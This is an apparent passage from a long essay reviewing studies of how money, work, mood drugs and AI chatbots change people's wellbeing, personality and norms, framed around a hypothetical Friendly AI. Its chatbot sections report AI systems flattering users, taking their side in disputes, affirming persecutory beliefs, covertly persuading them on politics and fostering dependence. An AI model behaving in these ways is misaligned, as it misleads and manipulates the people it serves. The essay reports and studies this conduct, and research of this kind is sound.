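The Swedish evidence counts against complete adaptation, at least for life satisfaction. Among players who had won at least 11 years earlier, each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.058 standard deviations. Satisfaction with finances did seem to fade somewhat. Nobody answered the questionnaire within five years of winning, so winners could also have felt an initial joy that faded before they were surveyed.

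*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports on a trial of 3,000 adults aged 21 to 40 with low incomes in Texas and Illinois. OpenResearch, which Futurism describes as Altman's nonprofit, conducted the research. Two charities gave 1,000 of the participants, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years and gave the rest $50 a month. The larger payment raised average household income by about 40%. Recipients of the larger payment reported greater wellbeing than the comparison group in the first year, but not in the second or third.

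Vivalt and colleagues note that the gains in financial health faded too, which suggests that adaptation is not the whole explanation. If recipients had merely got used to being better off, their finances should have stayed healthier while their feelings returned to normal. Recipients spent nearly all the money as it arrived, and they knew when the payments would stop. Swedish winners mostly spent their prizes slowly and remained wealthier for more than a decade. Lasting security may therefore do more for people than a temporary rise in income, and a Friendly AI could presumably make that security permanent.

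Neither study shows how people would feel if they became vastly richer. The Swedish estimates imply that life satisfaction rises by 0.38 standard deviations each time the natural logarithm of income rises by 1. One standard deviation was 1.93 points, so doubling someone's income should add 0.38 × 0.69 × 1.93, or about 0.5 points, and multiplying it by a hundred should add 3.4. The average player scored 7.2, so a hundredfold increase would bring them to 10.6 on a scale that ends at 10. The formula must therefore fail before people become that rich, and nobody has data from beyond the point where it fails.

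A lottery prize also makes the winner richer relative to other people, and Lindqvist and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this from the effect of the money itself. Some Harvard students and staff cared enough about relative position to prefer a lower income that put them ahead of others. If winners are more satisfied largely because they have overtaken their neighbours, an AI that enriched everyone equally would raise satisfaction much less.

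### Money and children's characters

Money seems to have changed children more than adults. In the 1990s the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, opened a casino and began paying every adult member a share of the profits. Researchers were already interviewing 1,420 children in the area, 350 of them American Indian, every year until they turned 16. *How Does Household Income Affect Child Personality Traits and Behaviors?* (Akee, Copeland and colleagues, 2018) used these interviews to study the effects of the payments, which added an average of about $3,500 a year, or 15%, to a household's income.

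By age 16, the youngest Cherokee children had lived with the payments for four years, a middle group for two, and the oldest not at all. The researchers compared the younger groups with the oldest, before and after the payments began. They then subtracted the corresponding differences among non-Indian children, whose families received nothing. This removes the effect of anything that changed for all the children in the area, such as the local schools.

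Children whose families received the money became more conscientious, by 0.21 standard deviations, and more agreeable, by 0.27. Their symptoms of anxiety and depression fell by 0.37 standard deviations and their behavioural problems by 0.23. Children who started with the most severe problems improved most. Parents in the families that received the money got on better with each other and with their children, and didn't work any less. A follow-up, *Child Mental Health, Family Circumstance, and Long-Term Success* (Akee, Copeland and Simeonova, 2024), found that the children still had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety at age 30.

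These changes are several times larger than any effect of $100,000 on Swedish adults, although even the youngest group's families had received only about $14,000 in total. But the families were not chosen at random, and a new casino may affect a tribe in other ways. Parents also rated their own children's personalities, and a parent under less strain may rate the same child more favorably. Neuroticism, the tendency to feel distress, apparently rose by 0.26 standard deviations while symptoms of distress fell, which suggests that the personality measures were rough.

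Swedish lottery wins brought no comparable improvement in winners' children. Akee and colleagues suggest this is partly because poor children in Sweden already have much better access to health care and schooling than those in the United States. If so, the Cherokee children benefited more from escaping hardship than from wealth itself. A Friendly AI that ended poverty might then make the next generation noticeably calmer and more considerate without editing anyone's mind, but it could not repeat this improvement once no child was poor.

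### Working less, but not much less

People who receive money they didn't earn tend to keep working. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, matched about 200,000 Swedish lottery players of working age to official earnings records. A prize of about $140,000 reduced the winner's yearly earnings by 5.5% of the average, mostly because winners worked fewer hours, and the reduction lasted more than ten years. Winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation.

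The American trial had a similar result. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group and earned about $1,800 a year less. The share who were working or looking for work was 4.1 percentage points lower. OpenResearch points out that employment and working hours rose in both groups during the study, but more in the comparison group. Recipients spent the extra time mainly on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement.

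According to OpenResearch, the money made recipients more interested in further education and in starting a business, but it did not significantly increase the number who earned a degree or started a business. Three years may have been too short to carry out some of these plans.

OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) reports that recipients also came to value work slightly more, with a 2% rise on an index of how important they thought it was. They became more likely to say that people should have to work to get Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes. In interviews, some who had found jobs during the trial credited their own effort and contrasted themselves with people they thought would have wasted the money. One woman, who had felt like "a little bit of a failure" when she depended on her family, used some of the payments to train for an insurance licence.

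So unearned income does not automatically weaken the norm that adults should earn a living. It may even strengthen the norm, if people want to show that they deserve the money. But $1,000 a month is too little for most families to live on, and anyone who quit would have needed a job again when the trial ended. People would be in a very different position if an AI met their needs for life.

### Unemployment and retirement

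*Marienthal* (1933), the classic study of life without work by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, describes the Austrian village of Marienthal after its textile factory closed around 1930. Nobody had a job in about three quarters of the village's 478 families. People had much more free time, but they borrowed only about half as many library books as before, even after the library stopped charging. Men walked slowly along the main street and often stopped, while women, who still had housework to do, walked faster. When the researchers asked men to account for their day, many could hardly say what they had done.

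The villagers were also very poor. The researchers classed families by their state of mind, and those they called "unbroken" had about 34 schillings a month per adult, compared with 19 for those they called apathetic. The researchers had no similar village with a working factory for comparison, so Marienthal can't show whether people suffered from losing their work or their wages.

In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley and colleagues separated the effects of work from those of income. They randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to three groups. For about two months, one group did simple paid work, another received the same amount of money without working, and the third received neither. Work improved wellbeing considerably more than money alone did, and 66% of those who had worked were willing to continue for a while without pay. This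 is good evidence that a job can matter for reasons other than income, but the result may not apply as strongly elsewhere, because people confined to a refugee camp have very little else to do.

In 2020 the Austrian employment service began a trial in Marienthal that guaranteed jobs to people who had been out of work for a long time. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner compared 62 participants who started at different times (*Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*, 2022). Those with jobs reported higher social standing, more structure in their days and a stronger sense of shared purpose. Kasy and Lehner detected no change in patience or attitudes to risk, but with so few participants they could easily have missed small changes.

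Many retired people do well without jobs. In *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (2021), Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans followed 8,113 older Americans. People who retire may differ from those who don't, so the researchers used the ages at which Americans qualify for a state pension, which prompt some people to retire regardless of how purposeful they feel. On average, retirement increased people's sense of purpose, mainly among those of lower social status who left jobs they disliked.

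Unemployed people seem to be less satisfied with their lives than retired people partly because of what others think of them. In *Changing Identity*, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014) studied Germans who moved straight from unemployment into retirement. Their daily lives hardly changed, since they had no job before or after, but they became more satisfied. They no longer belonged to a group that society expects to look for work.

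If a Friendly AI made everyone's labour unnecessary, many people might feel as the unemployed do now if the norm of earning a living survived, or more like pensioners if it faded. The comparison with pensioners may be too hopeful, because people respect pensioners partly for their decades of work, which a 25-year-old who had never needed a job would not have. None of these studies followed people in a society where nobody was expected to work.

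The economist Betsey Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, doubts that higher incomes would make up for a loss of purpose. Across 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely than those in rich ones to say their lives had an important purpose or meaning. The difference disappears once researchers account for religious belief, so poverty itself isn't what gives people purpose. In Japan, people with higher incomes report somewhat more *ikigai*, or sense of what makes life worth living, but *ikigai* is more strongly associated with volunteering and taking part in the community. These are correlations, and people who already feel purposeful may be more likely to volunteer. Still, the findings fit the lottery evidence that money improves people's opinion of their lives more than it improves other kinds of wellbeing.

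Stevenson also compares AI with 20th-century household machines. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners could have freed women from much of their housework, but at first people came to expect cleaner houses and more elaborate meals. In 1965 American mothers spent 32 hours a week on housework, more than mothers and fathers together spend now. Many felt that the effort had become pointless, and over the following decades large numbers took paid jobs. The comparison suggests that when a machine takes over people's work, they may raise their standards for a while. It is less reassuring about what they would do after that, because these women could move into an economy that still needed labour. A Friendly AI might remove that need, which is why Bostrom looks for purposes that don't depend on being useful.

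### Drugs that change mood and personality

A drug can act directly on the brain, whereas money and work affect feelings indirectly. In *Personality Change During Depression Treatment* (2009), Tony Tang, Robert DeRubeis and colleagues gave 120 depressed patients the antidepressant paroxetine, 60 a placebo and 60 cognitive therapy. After eight weeks, patients on paroxetine had become less neurotic and more extraverted. Their neuroticism had changed 6.8 times as much, and their extraversion 3.5 times as much, as that of placebo patients whose depression had improved equally. The drug therefore seems to have changed personality more than recovery from depression would explain. These ratios can exaggerate the drug's effect, however, because the placebo patients' personalities changed very little. The patients also rated themselves, and a drug that improves their mood may make their answers more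 positive.

Nearly all such trials involve ill people, who may be returning to what they were like before. *Selective Alteration of Personality and Social Behavior by Serotonergic Intervention* (Brian Knutson and colleagues, 1998) avoided this problem by giving 51 healthy volunteers either paroxetine or a placebo for four weeks. Those on the drug became less hostile and cooperated more when they solved a puzzle with a partner. The study was small and short, and the volunteers remained well within the normal range of human character, but it does show that a drug can make people who aren't ill somewhat easier to get on with.

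People often describe a single dose of psilocybin, the active ingredient of "magic mushrooms", as life-changing. Brandon Weiss and colleagues (2023) examined personality in a trial that gave 59 depressed patients either two large doses of psilocybin or six weeks of the antidepressant escitalopram, both with psychological support. Neuroticism fell in both groups and was still lower after six months. The psilocybin group changed a little more on several traits, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Since no group received only a placebo, some of the change may have come from the support or from natural recovery.

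In an earlier study of 52 healthy volunteers, Katherine MacLean, Matthew Johnson and Roland Griffiths (2011) found that those who had a mystical experience on psilocybin became more open to new ideas and experiences, and most of this increase lasted over a year. These people had volunteered for a study of this kind, so they were hardly typical. Patients can also usually tell whether they have taken psilocybin, which makes any placebo less convincing. Even on depression, the effect in larger trials has been modest. In 2025 the company Compass Pathways reported results for 258 patients whose depression had resisted other treatment. Six weeks after a single dose, patients given psilocybin had improved by 3.6 points more on a 60-point scale than those given a placebo.

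These drugs move people along scales on which people already differ. None of them has produced a new human emotion or removed one entirely. That fits Yudkowsky's view that minds are hard to edit, but it also reflects the fact that companies develop the drugs to relieve illness with as few other effects as possible. Regulators would also be unlikely to approve a trial meant to give healthy people a radically different character. The trials are therefore better evidence that personality can change than they are of how much it could change.

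### Drugs that weaken a desire

Semaglutide and similar drugs imitate GLP-1, a hormone that helps regulate appetite, and doctors prescribe them for diabetes and obesity. Many patients said they had lost interest in alcohol too. Christian Hendershot and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*. They gave 48 heavy drinkers either a low dose of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks, and then served them alcohol in a laboratory. Those on the drug drank less in the laboratory and reported weaker cravings. In daily life they had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they drank on about as many days as before.

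Exenatide, an older drug of the same type, did less well in a larger trial. Mette Kruse Klausen and colleagues (2022) gave 127 patients with alcohol use disorder either exenatide or a placebo for 26 weeks. The drug did not significantly reduce their number of heavy drinking days overall, though it seemed to among patients with obesity. It is too early to say how strong or lasting the effect on drinking is.

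The participants in the 2025 trial were not seeking treatment for their drinking. Semaglutide therefore seems to have weakened a desire they had not set out to lose, without persuading them of anything or removing the alcohol. If they approved of the change afterwards, their approval would be open to the same doubt as a wirehead's contentment, because the treatment may have produced it. People can at least stop taking semaglutide, and their appetite for food usually returns when they do.

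In a late 2025 poll by the health research organisation KFF, about one in eight American adults said they were taking a GLP-1 drug. Use this widespread could change social life in ways that a trial comparing individuals can't measure. Someone who loses interest in drinking during a trial still has friends who meet in bars. If most of those friends lost interest too, they might meet somewhere else, and the remaining drinkers would find it harder to get company.

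## What today's AI is already doing to thought, feeling and norms

Chatbots have reached far more people than GLP-1 drugs have. ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users in 2025. Researchers have begun randomised trials of how regular use affects people's feelings, opinions and skills.

Companies sell these products and train them partly on the answers users approve of at the time, which may not be the answers they would approve of after thinking it over. The trials can show how a machine influences people, and roughly how strongly, but a Friendly AI that acted on people's considered wishes might use that influence very differently. The results most relevant to a Friendly AI are those caused by the help itself rather than by faults in the product.

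### Company and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke, and what they talked about. Participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so something else, such as a holiday or a change of season, could explain both results.

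The differences between the randomly assigned groups were very small. People who spoke to the chatbot ended up a little less lonely than those who typed, and people assigned personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who chose their own. Heavy users became lonelier, saw less of other people and grew more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more eager to chat.

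Other trials compared chatbot users with people who didn't use one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) compared daily conversations with a companion chatbot, which imitates a friend or partner, with daily word games. After three weeks they found no significant effect on loneliness or relationships. Chatbot users had reported a stronger wish to connect with others after one and two weeks, whereas one would expect a weaker wish if the chatbot had satisfied it. In a week-long experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt less lonely after each session, and on four of the seven days they were less lonely than a comparison group. Companion chatbots seem to relieve loneliness for an hour or so, but there is little sign yet that the relief builds up.

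*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an experiment in which texting a randomly chosen stranger every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion did. Participants had briefly met the strangers in person beforehand, which may account for some of the difference.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative trial. The researchers paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce this. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations and their in-person contact rose by 0.18. Their mood, general wellbeing and working hours did not detectably change. Two weeks after the trial ended,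 the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though nearly 30% of participants had stopped responding by then.

About 84% of participants had used ChatGPT mostly for work and other practical tasks, and a fifth had never used it socially. In written comments, 8% of the two-week group described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Others said they had fewer distractions or paid more attention in conversation, and 42% noticed little or no change. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have given something up for a fortnight may make a special effort to go out.

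ChatGPT could have this effect without being flawed. If people ask a machine instead of a colleague, a better machine should replace more of those conversations. The trial therefore gives modest support to the worry that people will see less of one another as they need one another less. It is also somewhat reassuring, because people who had used ChatGPT daily went back to each other within days of losing it.

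### Flattery and quarrels

Chatbots may also affect how people treat the friends they still see. *Sycophancy* is an AI's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that they were, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

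Three experiments then tested how such answers affect people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute of this kind and read either a flattering answer or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a flattering or an unflattering chatbot. The table shows how those who were flattered differed from those who weren't.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
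|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with an answer labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither the tone nor the label detectably changed these results. The researchers reported in an earlier version of the paper that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often, which may partly explain the results.

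Everyone in these experiments received either a flattering answer or a franker one, so it is unclear whether flattery made people less willing to apologise or frankness made them more willing. If it was the frankness, an honest AI could leave people more conciliatory than they are now. The researchers measured what participants intended to do, and did not follow them to see who apologised.

Participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred a chatbot that challenged them were more likely to praise its objectivity.

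The same researchers ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot. Users of the flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent just as much time with other people and did not feel significantly less understood by them. But they felt only 0.13 points better understood by people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.56 points among users of the neutral one.

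Ibrahim and colleagues think effortless understanding from a machine raises the standard by which people judge their friends. A Friendly AI would presumably not flatter anyone, but it might really understand people better than their friends do, and it would never be tired or in a hurry. If people judge their friends by comparing them with the machine, an honest machine could make friends seem disappointing too.

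### Changing people's minds

Flattery leaves people with the opinions they already have, but chatbots can also change opinions in a single conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive widely available model, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

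Personal information about the user increased persuasion by less than one point. The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI against people, including four world debating champions, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000.

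| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Further points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. In another test, with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

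These participants had agreed to discuss a topic that the researchers chose. In everyday use, most people want help with things like recipes or spreadsheets, and an assistant has few natural openings to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during everyday use with 3,160 American voters, who used a specially built chatbot for their ordinary tasks. For some, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Others used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If the question had been on a ballot, these effects would correspond to 1 and 21 percentage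 points.

The covert version failed largely because basic income often didn't come up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The contrast with the open conversation is somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. In a side experiment on social media, the effect shrank from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks.

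Changing people's opinions may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments with petitions in which the size of an AI's effect on attitudes did not predict its effect on behaviour. A strategy based on information was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting people to sign.

Yudkowsky guessed that a Friendly AI would not argue with people. If he was right, the trial by Velez and colleagues suggests that its views would spread slowly, since passing remarks barely changed anyone's views. But people might well ask such an AI how they should live, and that kind of conversation does change minds. The experiments give little support to the hope that an AI with so many facts at its disposal would only make people better informed. In the basic income trial, the chatbot argued against whatever each person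 already believed, and its open arguments moved supporters and opponents in opposite directions, so they can't all have been moving towards the truth. A Friendly AI would have to limit itself to arguments that worked because they were sound, and its users would have trouble checking that it had.

### Skills that people stop practising

When AI does a task for someone, that person misses the practice. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems than classmates without one, but scored 17% lower than those classmates in an exam without AI. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

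Research on AI in education has grown quickly, and much of it is poor. Barshay's *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (2026) describes an audit that found serious flaws in 39 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool earlier results. All 39 were favourable to AI. For *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues kept only 52 of 1,686 papers, selecting those with strong evidence of cause and effect.

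*Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026), an article in Education Week, describes a research review which concluded that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work, though neither use helps consistently. Brazilian undergraduates finished a presentation faster with AI but then did worse on a surprise test of its ideas. Canadian beginners who had AI write complete programs for them showed little understanding of how the programs worked. But American college students who studied unfamiliar material with ordinary chatbots did better on later tests taken without AI. Schwartz notes that almost every use came with caveats. Most of the studies followed university students, and the longest-lasting gains the reviewers describe were still there after about a week, so nobody yet knows what ten years of schooling with AI would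 do.

Evidence from outside experiments also suggests that students use AI to skip work. On one American mathematics platform, some practice problems were easy to paste into ChatGPT, while others relied on graphs that were harder to copy. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the problems they could easily paste than on the graph problems. They also did relatively worse on the easily pasted type in supervised tests, where AI would have been harder to use. As Walker and colleagues point out, students often enjoy learning with AI even when they learn no more from it, so they may not notice when they are learning less.

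As with loneliness, people lose skills because the AI's help works. A Friendly AI could give hints, as the Turkish tutor did, but it would have to decide whether a student who asked for the answer wanted only that or wanted to learn. Yudkowsky's helper faced the same choice when Fred asked for the wrong box, and one of its options was to let him make the mistake. How much a lost skill matters depends on whether anyone will need it again. If an AI were always available, forgetting long division might be no worse than forgetting how to steer by the stars.

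### Handing over judgement

Losing the habit of judging for oneself would be more serious. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time. Their co-author Duvenaud doubts that perfectly aligned personal AIs would be enough to protect people.

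By their definition, a conversation disempowers someone if it leaves them with false beliefs about the world, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or with actions that don't fit their values. Losing the ability to navigate by the stars doesn't count, because a person with GPS can still see the world accurately and act on what matters to them.

The researchers could not see into people's lives, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. Severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a typical case, the AI agreed with a user who believed that relatives or government agents were persecuting them. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships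 and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Another Claude model classified the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so this is a lenient test. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as users acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

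Over 50 to 100 exchanges, some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages and how many hours to wait before sending them. They appear to have sent the messages more or less as written. This is an early and voluntary form of the "puppeted" life that Amodei fears. A few later regretted such messages, and one summary of their reactions includes the phrase "it wasn't me".

Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers can't tell whether the models changed or different people began sending feedback. The approval ratings fit Yudkowsky's distinction between a decision and a volition. A thumbs-up records what someone likes now, as when Fred asked for box A, while the regret comes after the person has found out what was in the box. An AI that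 learned only from thumbs-ups would give Fred the wrong box, because he would approve of it before he knew what was inside.

A Friendly AI should do better at this, but the problem might remain. Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their own values. An AI that substitutes its judgement for the user's therefore risks disempowering them, even if its intentions are good. On this view, someone who followed a Friendly AI's advice in everything could live very well but never discover their own values, which would be an important loss.

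### Borrowed words

AI has also begun to affect how people talk, although nobody intended it to. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, analysed about 740,000 hours of academic talks and podcasts. After ChatGPT was released, speakers abruptly began to use words it favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often. Some may have been reading scripts written with AI's help, but the increase also appeared in conversational podcasts.

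Writing may also be growing more alike. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked nearly 300 people to write very short stories and offered some of them ideas from AI. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be better on average, and weaker writers gained most. But those stories also resembled one another more than stories written without AI. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, and the similarity showed only when the stories were compared.

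People's vocabulary has changed, but the change is shallow, since a person can say "delve" and think exactly as before. It is also partly reversible. Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta (2025) found that "delve" became less common in scientific abstracts soon after people pointed out in early 2024 that ChatGPT overused it, while less noticeable words that ChatGPT favours kept spreading. People can apparently resist a machine's influence once they notice it. A Friendly AI that talked to everyone could spread its habits much further, and would have to decide whether to vary its style on purpose.

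### New rules about AI

People have begun to form norms about AI itself, and mathematicians have gone furthest. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports that by late November 2026 about half of new mathematics papers disclosed a contribution from AI. Mathematicians have thus changed their conduct by both using AI and disclosing it, though nobody can count those who use it without saying so. They have not agreed on who deserves the credit. Thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans, while OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic names Claude as the author.

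Schools have so far responded to AI mostly by changing their rules. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Education Week, 2026) reports that the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. These announcements don't show that children have stopped using AI, especially at home. A complete ban would also stop students from using AI for explanations and practice, which Walker and colleagues found more promising than having AI do the work.

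In one of the Stanford review's studies, giving teachers an AI tool reduced their students' motivation and confidence. Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*, reported that knowing a teacher has used AI can have this effect. If so, students care whether a person has made an effort for them as well as whether the lesson is good, so better AI lessons might not satisfy them.

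The newest rule covers how people treat AI models. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from 12 November (Business Standard covered it in *Can AI 'feel' pain?*). The ban applies only in extreme cases and allows ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, holds that AI systems are not conscious and don't suffer. TechSpot reported in December that he had called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that a model that learns in training that its welfare matters will be very hard to control.

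Suleyman's argument doesn't depend on his company's competition with Anthropic, and it could be right even if the models do suffer. For now, the ban is one company's condition of service. Most users would never have broken it, and it has been in force for less than a month, so it isn't evidence that people have become kinder to machines. It would become a social norm if people began to disapprove of a friend who tormented a chatbot. A Friendly AI need not be sentient, so people who lived with one might keep disagreeing about whether they owed it kindness.

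## What people say they want and expect

A Friendly AI that let people refuse changes could change them only as much as they allowed. If it offered to remove jealousy and hardly anyone agreed, most people would stay jealous, however good its reasons. Even coherent extrapolated volition, which is based on what people would want if they knew more, not on what they say they want, has to start from the minds people have now. Surveys of people's wishes are therefore evidence about which offers they would accept first, but weaker evidence about what people would eventually be like.

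Wishes and expectations need separate treatment, since someone can expect AI to weaken friendship while hoping that it won't.

### How much of a good thing is enough

Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, asked people how much happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem they would choose if they could have any amount. Their first study had 2,392 participants in nine countries and regions, and their second had 5,650 in 27. A commercial company recruited the participants online, and those in the first study were fairly well educated.

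When people rated their ideal levels of things such as happiness and health from 0 to 100, the averages were mostly 70 or 80. In the first study, more than a third chose perfect health, but very few wanted permanent bliss, since fewer than one in ten chose 100 for happiness, defined as "only happiness, no sadness ever".

Participants were also modest about intelligence and lifespan. The average ideal IQ in the first study was about 123, higher than that of roughly nine in ten people today. Assuming normal aging, the median participant wanted to live to 90. With a pill that gave eternal youth, the median rose only to 120, although 29% wanted to live forever.

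The longest life on record is 122 years, so many participants may have picked the top of the range they knew. Whether a healthy, youthful woman of 119 would want to die next year is a very different question. The answers also varied widely by country. In the second study, the median answer, assuming eternal youth, was 100 years in Japan and South Korea, 250 in the United States, and 500 in Spain and Peru.

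People's ideals for themselves were lower in countries with a strong Buddhist, Confucian or Hindu influence, averaging about 72 compared with 78 elsewhere. Hornsey and colleagues suggest that these traditions teach people to see good and bad experiences as linked, but the researchers didn't measure this way of thinking directly.

Ideals may also rise as life gets easier. Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, reanalysed surveys from 61 countries. People in richer, better educated and more individualistic countries set a higher ideal for satisfaction with life, even after the researchers allowed for how satisfied they already were. If security makes people want more happiness, a Friendly AI that made everyone secure would raise their ideals, and today's ideals would underestimate what they later wanted. But a comparison between countries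 can't establish that security has this effect, and Krys and colleagues think the differences grew out of cultures that formed over centuries. The participants were also describing how an ideal person would answer, which may not be what they wanted for themselves.

### Which traits people would change

In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin asked healthy young people whether they would take drugs to improve various abilities. Participants were much more willing to improve their memory than traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as how comfortable they felt with other people. Their moral views predicted whether they thought a drug should be legal, but not whether they would take it.

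The reluctance disappeared when an advertisement presented a drug as enabling people to be themselves, instead of making them more than themselves. Participants then became as interested in changing a fundamental trait as a less fundamental one. An AI might therefore be able to get people to accept a change in personality just by describing it differently. An honest AI would have trouble finding a neutral description, because both versions of the advertisement could be true of the same drug.

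Erica Baranski and colleagues (2021) surveyed 13,278 students in 55 countries and Hong Kong, and 60% said they were trying to change their personalities. The most common aim was to become more emotionally stable, followed by becoming more conscientious and more outgoing. In a trial with 1,523 participants, Mirjam Stieger and colleagues (2021) tested a smartphone app that coached people towards a personality change they had chosen. After three months, participants reported changes in the direction they wanted, and these were still there three months later. Friends and relatives noticed the change in people who had wanted more of a trait, but not reliably in those who had wanted less of one.

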